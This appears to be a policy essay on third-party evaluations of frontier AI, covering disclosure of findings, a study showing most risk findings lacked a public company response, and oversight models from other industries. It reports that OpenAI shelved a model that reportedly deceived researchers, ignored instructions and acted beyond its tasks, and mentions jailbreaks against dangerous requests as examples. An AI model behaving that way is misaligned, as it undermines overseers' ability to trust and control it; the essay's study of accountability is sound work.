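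Who should decide what to withhold depends on the reason for secrecy. The owner of a test should decide which questions to withhold, because it has the strongest interest in keeping the test useful. A government institute with the right expertise should decide whether to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or attack a network, after hearing from the evaluator and the developer. Developers should be able to ask evaluators to leave out trade secrets, but someone else should judge whether a detail is one. None of these reasons would justify withholding a result merely because it is embarrassing.

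Evaluators can also disclose more to some audiences than to others. Canada's institute distinguishes three: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. If a tester found a universal jailbreak, the public could learn that it took 30 hours to find and worked on nine of ten dangerous requests. Government institutes could receive an outline of the method to try on other models, and the developer would get the exact prompts it needs to repair the safeguard.

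For every withheld detail, the public record should list the general reason, who decided, and a date for reconsidering. The repository would need a longer default period than the 30 business days in the EU's code of practice, perhaps a year. The detail would then become public unless whoever decided to withhold it renewed the restriction and explained why.

Even a short entry can show attackers where to look, for example if it reveals that the signatories are withholding a flaw in a particular algorithm. In rare cases, publication of the entry itself would therefore have to be delayed. A second institute should have to agree to the delay, because otherwise one government could hide a finding completely.

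The Network's members are the obvious candidates to give this second opinion because they have the expertise and already work together. A reviewer from outside the United States should assess any finding about an American model, but it could do so only if the US government let it see the evidence. That access is not assured, since the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

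## How companies responded to 449 outside evaluation reports

On 18 November 2026, nine days after the Paris Call, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings. They examined 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%).

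That figure is easy to misread, because a company that quietly fixed a weakness counts the same as one that did nothing.

### From 1,120 findings to 179

The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the list in two steps.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
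|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on evidence and point to a credible safety hazard of the kind described in developers' own public safety frameworks. These criteria would exclude a test that found nothing dangerous or a complaint about "leading models" in general.

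Using the developers' frameworks makes the result harder to dismiss, because a company can't easily call a hazard trivial when its industry has promised to guard against it. But a harm outside those frameworks would not count, however serious it was. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't choose the cut-off that gave the most striking figure.

The 86% figure still depends on a judgment about whether each response was proportionate. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which both call for deeper outside scrutiny. The figure would be more reliable if a group with no stake in that argument classified the same findings and got a similar result.

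### What counted as a response

A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly. Suppose a university team reports a jailbreak that gets a model to answer nine in ten requests about nerve agents. The company could react in several ways:

| What the company does | Does it count? |
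|---|---|
| Thanks the team and says it takes safety seriously | No, because nothing has changed |
| Blocks the jailbreak and tells nobody | No, because the fix is not public |
| Announces a new filter without mentioning the team's report | No, because it does not attribute the fix |
| Credits the team but blocks only one of many wordings that work | Probably not, because the fix is too small for the risk |
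| Credits the team and announces a filter that stops the method | Yes |

Real cases can be less clear. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included early results from the British institute's supply-chain test, which came too late for the study. The card would not count just for reporting these results, because reporting a result is not a mitigation. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their safeguard work with the American and British institutes. Those accounts could count for any finding that the companies linked to a particular fix.

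Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had a response that met the definition. Policymakers made documented use of 40 of all 211 adverse findings, but in only one case did this involve binding action, which compels someone to act. Such action can be forceful. In June 2026, for example, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

### How far private fixes could explain the figure

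Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 findings led to fixes that the companies did not announce or did not attribute to the findings. The table shows how much that number could change the result.

| Share of the 154 with an undocumented fix | Findings with any fix, out of 179 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 14% |
| A quarter | 64 | 36% |
| Half | 102 | 57% |
| Three quarters | 141 | 79% |

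Companies would need to have fixed 65 of the 154 in this way for most of the 179 findings to have had a response. That is possible, because evaluators and developers have private channels. The AI Security Institute says independent evaluations give companies feedback and describes evaluators as a "constructive partner" to developers.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. If an assessor found a weakness in an early version, OpenAI could fix it before launch without disclosing it. The company said in the same survey that it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

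Other developers disclose even less about this stage. At Google DeepMind, internal experts review the material from outside tests, rate how severe any harm would be and write their own reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The company could fix a problem because of such a report without the public learning of the report or the fix. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so readers could not trace a later fix to a particular evaluator. Confidentiality agreements can also stop evaluators from describing a fix.

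System cards would be an obvious place to document responses, but they cite few outside evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card. Some of the outside evaluators receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate.

A few of the missing responses may have innocent explanations. A finding from late August 2026 was less than three months old when the study came out. A developer that has published a model's weights can add safeguards to the next version but cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

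Companies may also have missed some findings. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) argues that many researchers never report the flaws they find, because they lack legal protection and have no central place to send a report. Others tell one developer but not the competitors whose models have the same flaw. This excuse is weaker for the findings in the study, since all of them were public and a large AI company has the resources to read 449 reports.

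The 25 documented responses may also overstate how many problems were fixed, because a company may announce a fix that doesn't work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies rarely test a model both before and after adding mitigations. If a company reports only that a jailbreak now works on 30% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether the fix cut the rate substantially, from 90%, or barely, from 35%.

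The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. That conclusion is justified, but a headline saying that companies ignored 86% of the dangers would not be.

Still, private fixes probably do not explain the whole gap. A company could write "we changed the model after this report" without revealing a dangerous method or a trade secret, and it would get credit for doing so. Lawyers may advise against admitting that an earlier version was unsafe, but that advice protects the company rather than the public. Even when a company has fixed a weakness, its silence does harm because customers cannot tell whether the weakness remains and other developers cannot learn from the fix.

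A separate count of Chinese companies' models has the same limitation. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only 9 had a result available by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private. But the Belfer study starts from findings that were already public, so the companies in it can't explain their silence by saying that the problem was secret.

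### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes take much more drastic action based on their own tests. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

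OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. It was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made these tendencies more dangerous because nobody would be checking each step.

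This is good evidence that a developer can act on a bad loss-of-control result even when it has a strong commercial reason not to. The Belfer study's method would not have recorded this case, because OpenAI's own staff did the testing. So a low rate of public responses to outsiders does not mean companies ignore test results in general.

However, OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided how much to reveal. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, although the British institute's tests had raised concerns about that model too. The two decisions may well be consistent, since OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the attacks in the institute's test. But outsiders would need comparable results for both models to know why one met the standard and the other did not. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra if the same evidence had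 come from an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about critical capabilities and safety mitigations. This gives outsiders a supporting role, in which they supply evidence and the developer decides what to do about it.

### How other industries handle bad findings

The Belfer researchers compare the accountability structures around AI evaluators with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. American examples show how an adverse finding in each of these industries can lead to a formal procedure:

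- **Food.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if a company refuses to withdraw contaminated food.
- **Drugs.** A company needs the FDA's approval before it sells a new drug. If inspectors later find serious violations, the agency can send a warning letter, which normally gives the company 15 working days to explain in writing how it will correct them.
- **Energy.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so they can return the next day to see whether the operator has fixed a fault.
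- **Transport.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Transportation Department must answer each recommendation it receives within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.
- **Finance.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that works under a government regulator, can fine brokerage firms or expel them.

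AI companies have shown interest in the financial industry's model of oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body similar to FINRA in July 2026, and that by September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. FINRA has influence because brokers need its permission to trade with the public, so a testing body that AI companies could leave at any time would have much less influence.

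The comparison has limits. A food inspector can test for salmonella with an established method, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that frontier assessment has no settled science. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. If one evaluator's score could automatically stop a release, a faulty marking program might keep a safe model off the market. Few people have the skills to catch such errors, and most of them work for private companies.

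The transport model therefore looks like the best one to start with. Under a duty to reply, a company can dispute an evaluator's result, but it has to give reasons that other experts can examine. A government would still need stronger powers for the most dangerous cases, such as a possible attack on a power grid, because a company could argue its refusal well and still leave the danger in place.

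### Five mechanisms and the Paris Call

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently on outside findings. The Paris Call includes part of a mechanism for access and very little of the other four.

| Mechanism | What it has to ensure | What the Paris Call contains |
|---|---|---|
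| Access | Evaluators can see enough to find the problem | Partly present: developers support evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Response | The company answers the finding | Absent |
| Remediation | Somebody reduces the risk | Absent as a duty to act on a finding |
| Verification | Somebody independent checks the fix | An aim in two of the three published versions, but not a commitment |
| Follow-up | Somebody returns later and checks again | Absent: no dates or review meeting |

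Outside the Call, access also depends on the developer's discretion. In the safety frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". The Call's wording is close to what these companies had already written.

Access also achieves little without the other mechanisms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proposal for a US federal framework would make evaluation mandatory but would not let the evaluator block deployment. A company could comply by giving the evaluator access and then release the model whatever the result.

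To see how the five mechanisms would work together, suppose an evaluator with adequate access finds in March that a model helps users attack hospital networks. The company has 30 days to accept or dispute the finding. It accepts, and adds a filter in April. The evaluator repeats the original test in May and finds the success rate has fallen from 60% to 5%. It tests again in September because the company has updated the model and criminals have had time to discover new tricks. The Paris Call would not require the company to do anything after March.

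Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose to approved government bodies, in a standard form, a model's capabilities before and after mitigation. This could be one way to make the verification step routine. GovAI, an AI governance research group, recommends that evaluators embedded in a company work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If the same weakness appeared in two successive reports, readers would know that the company had not dealt with it. GovAI also wants clear escalation rules so that evaluators know whom to turn to if the company does not act.

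Laws can supply some of what the Call lacks. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. These audits check whether a company follows the law, but they may not check whether it has fixed each weakness that evaluators report.

Without waiting for a law, the signatories could add two fields to each record in the planned repository, one for the developer's reply and one for the result of a repeat test. Empty fields would show everyone which findings still needed an answer, though they would not prove that the company had done nothing.
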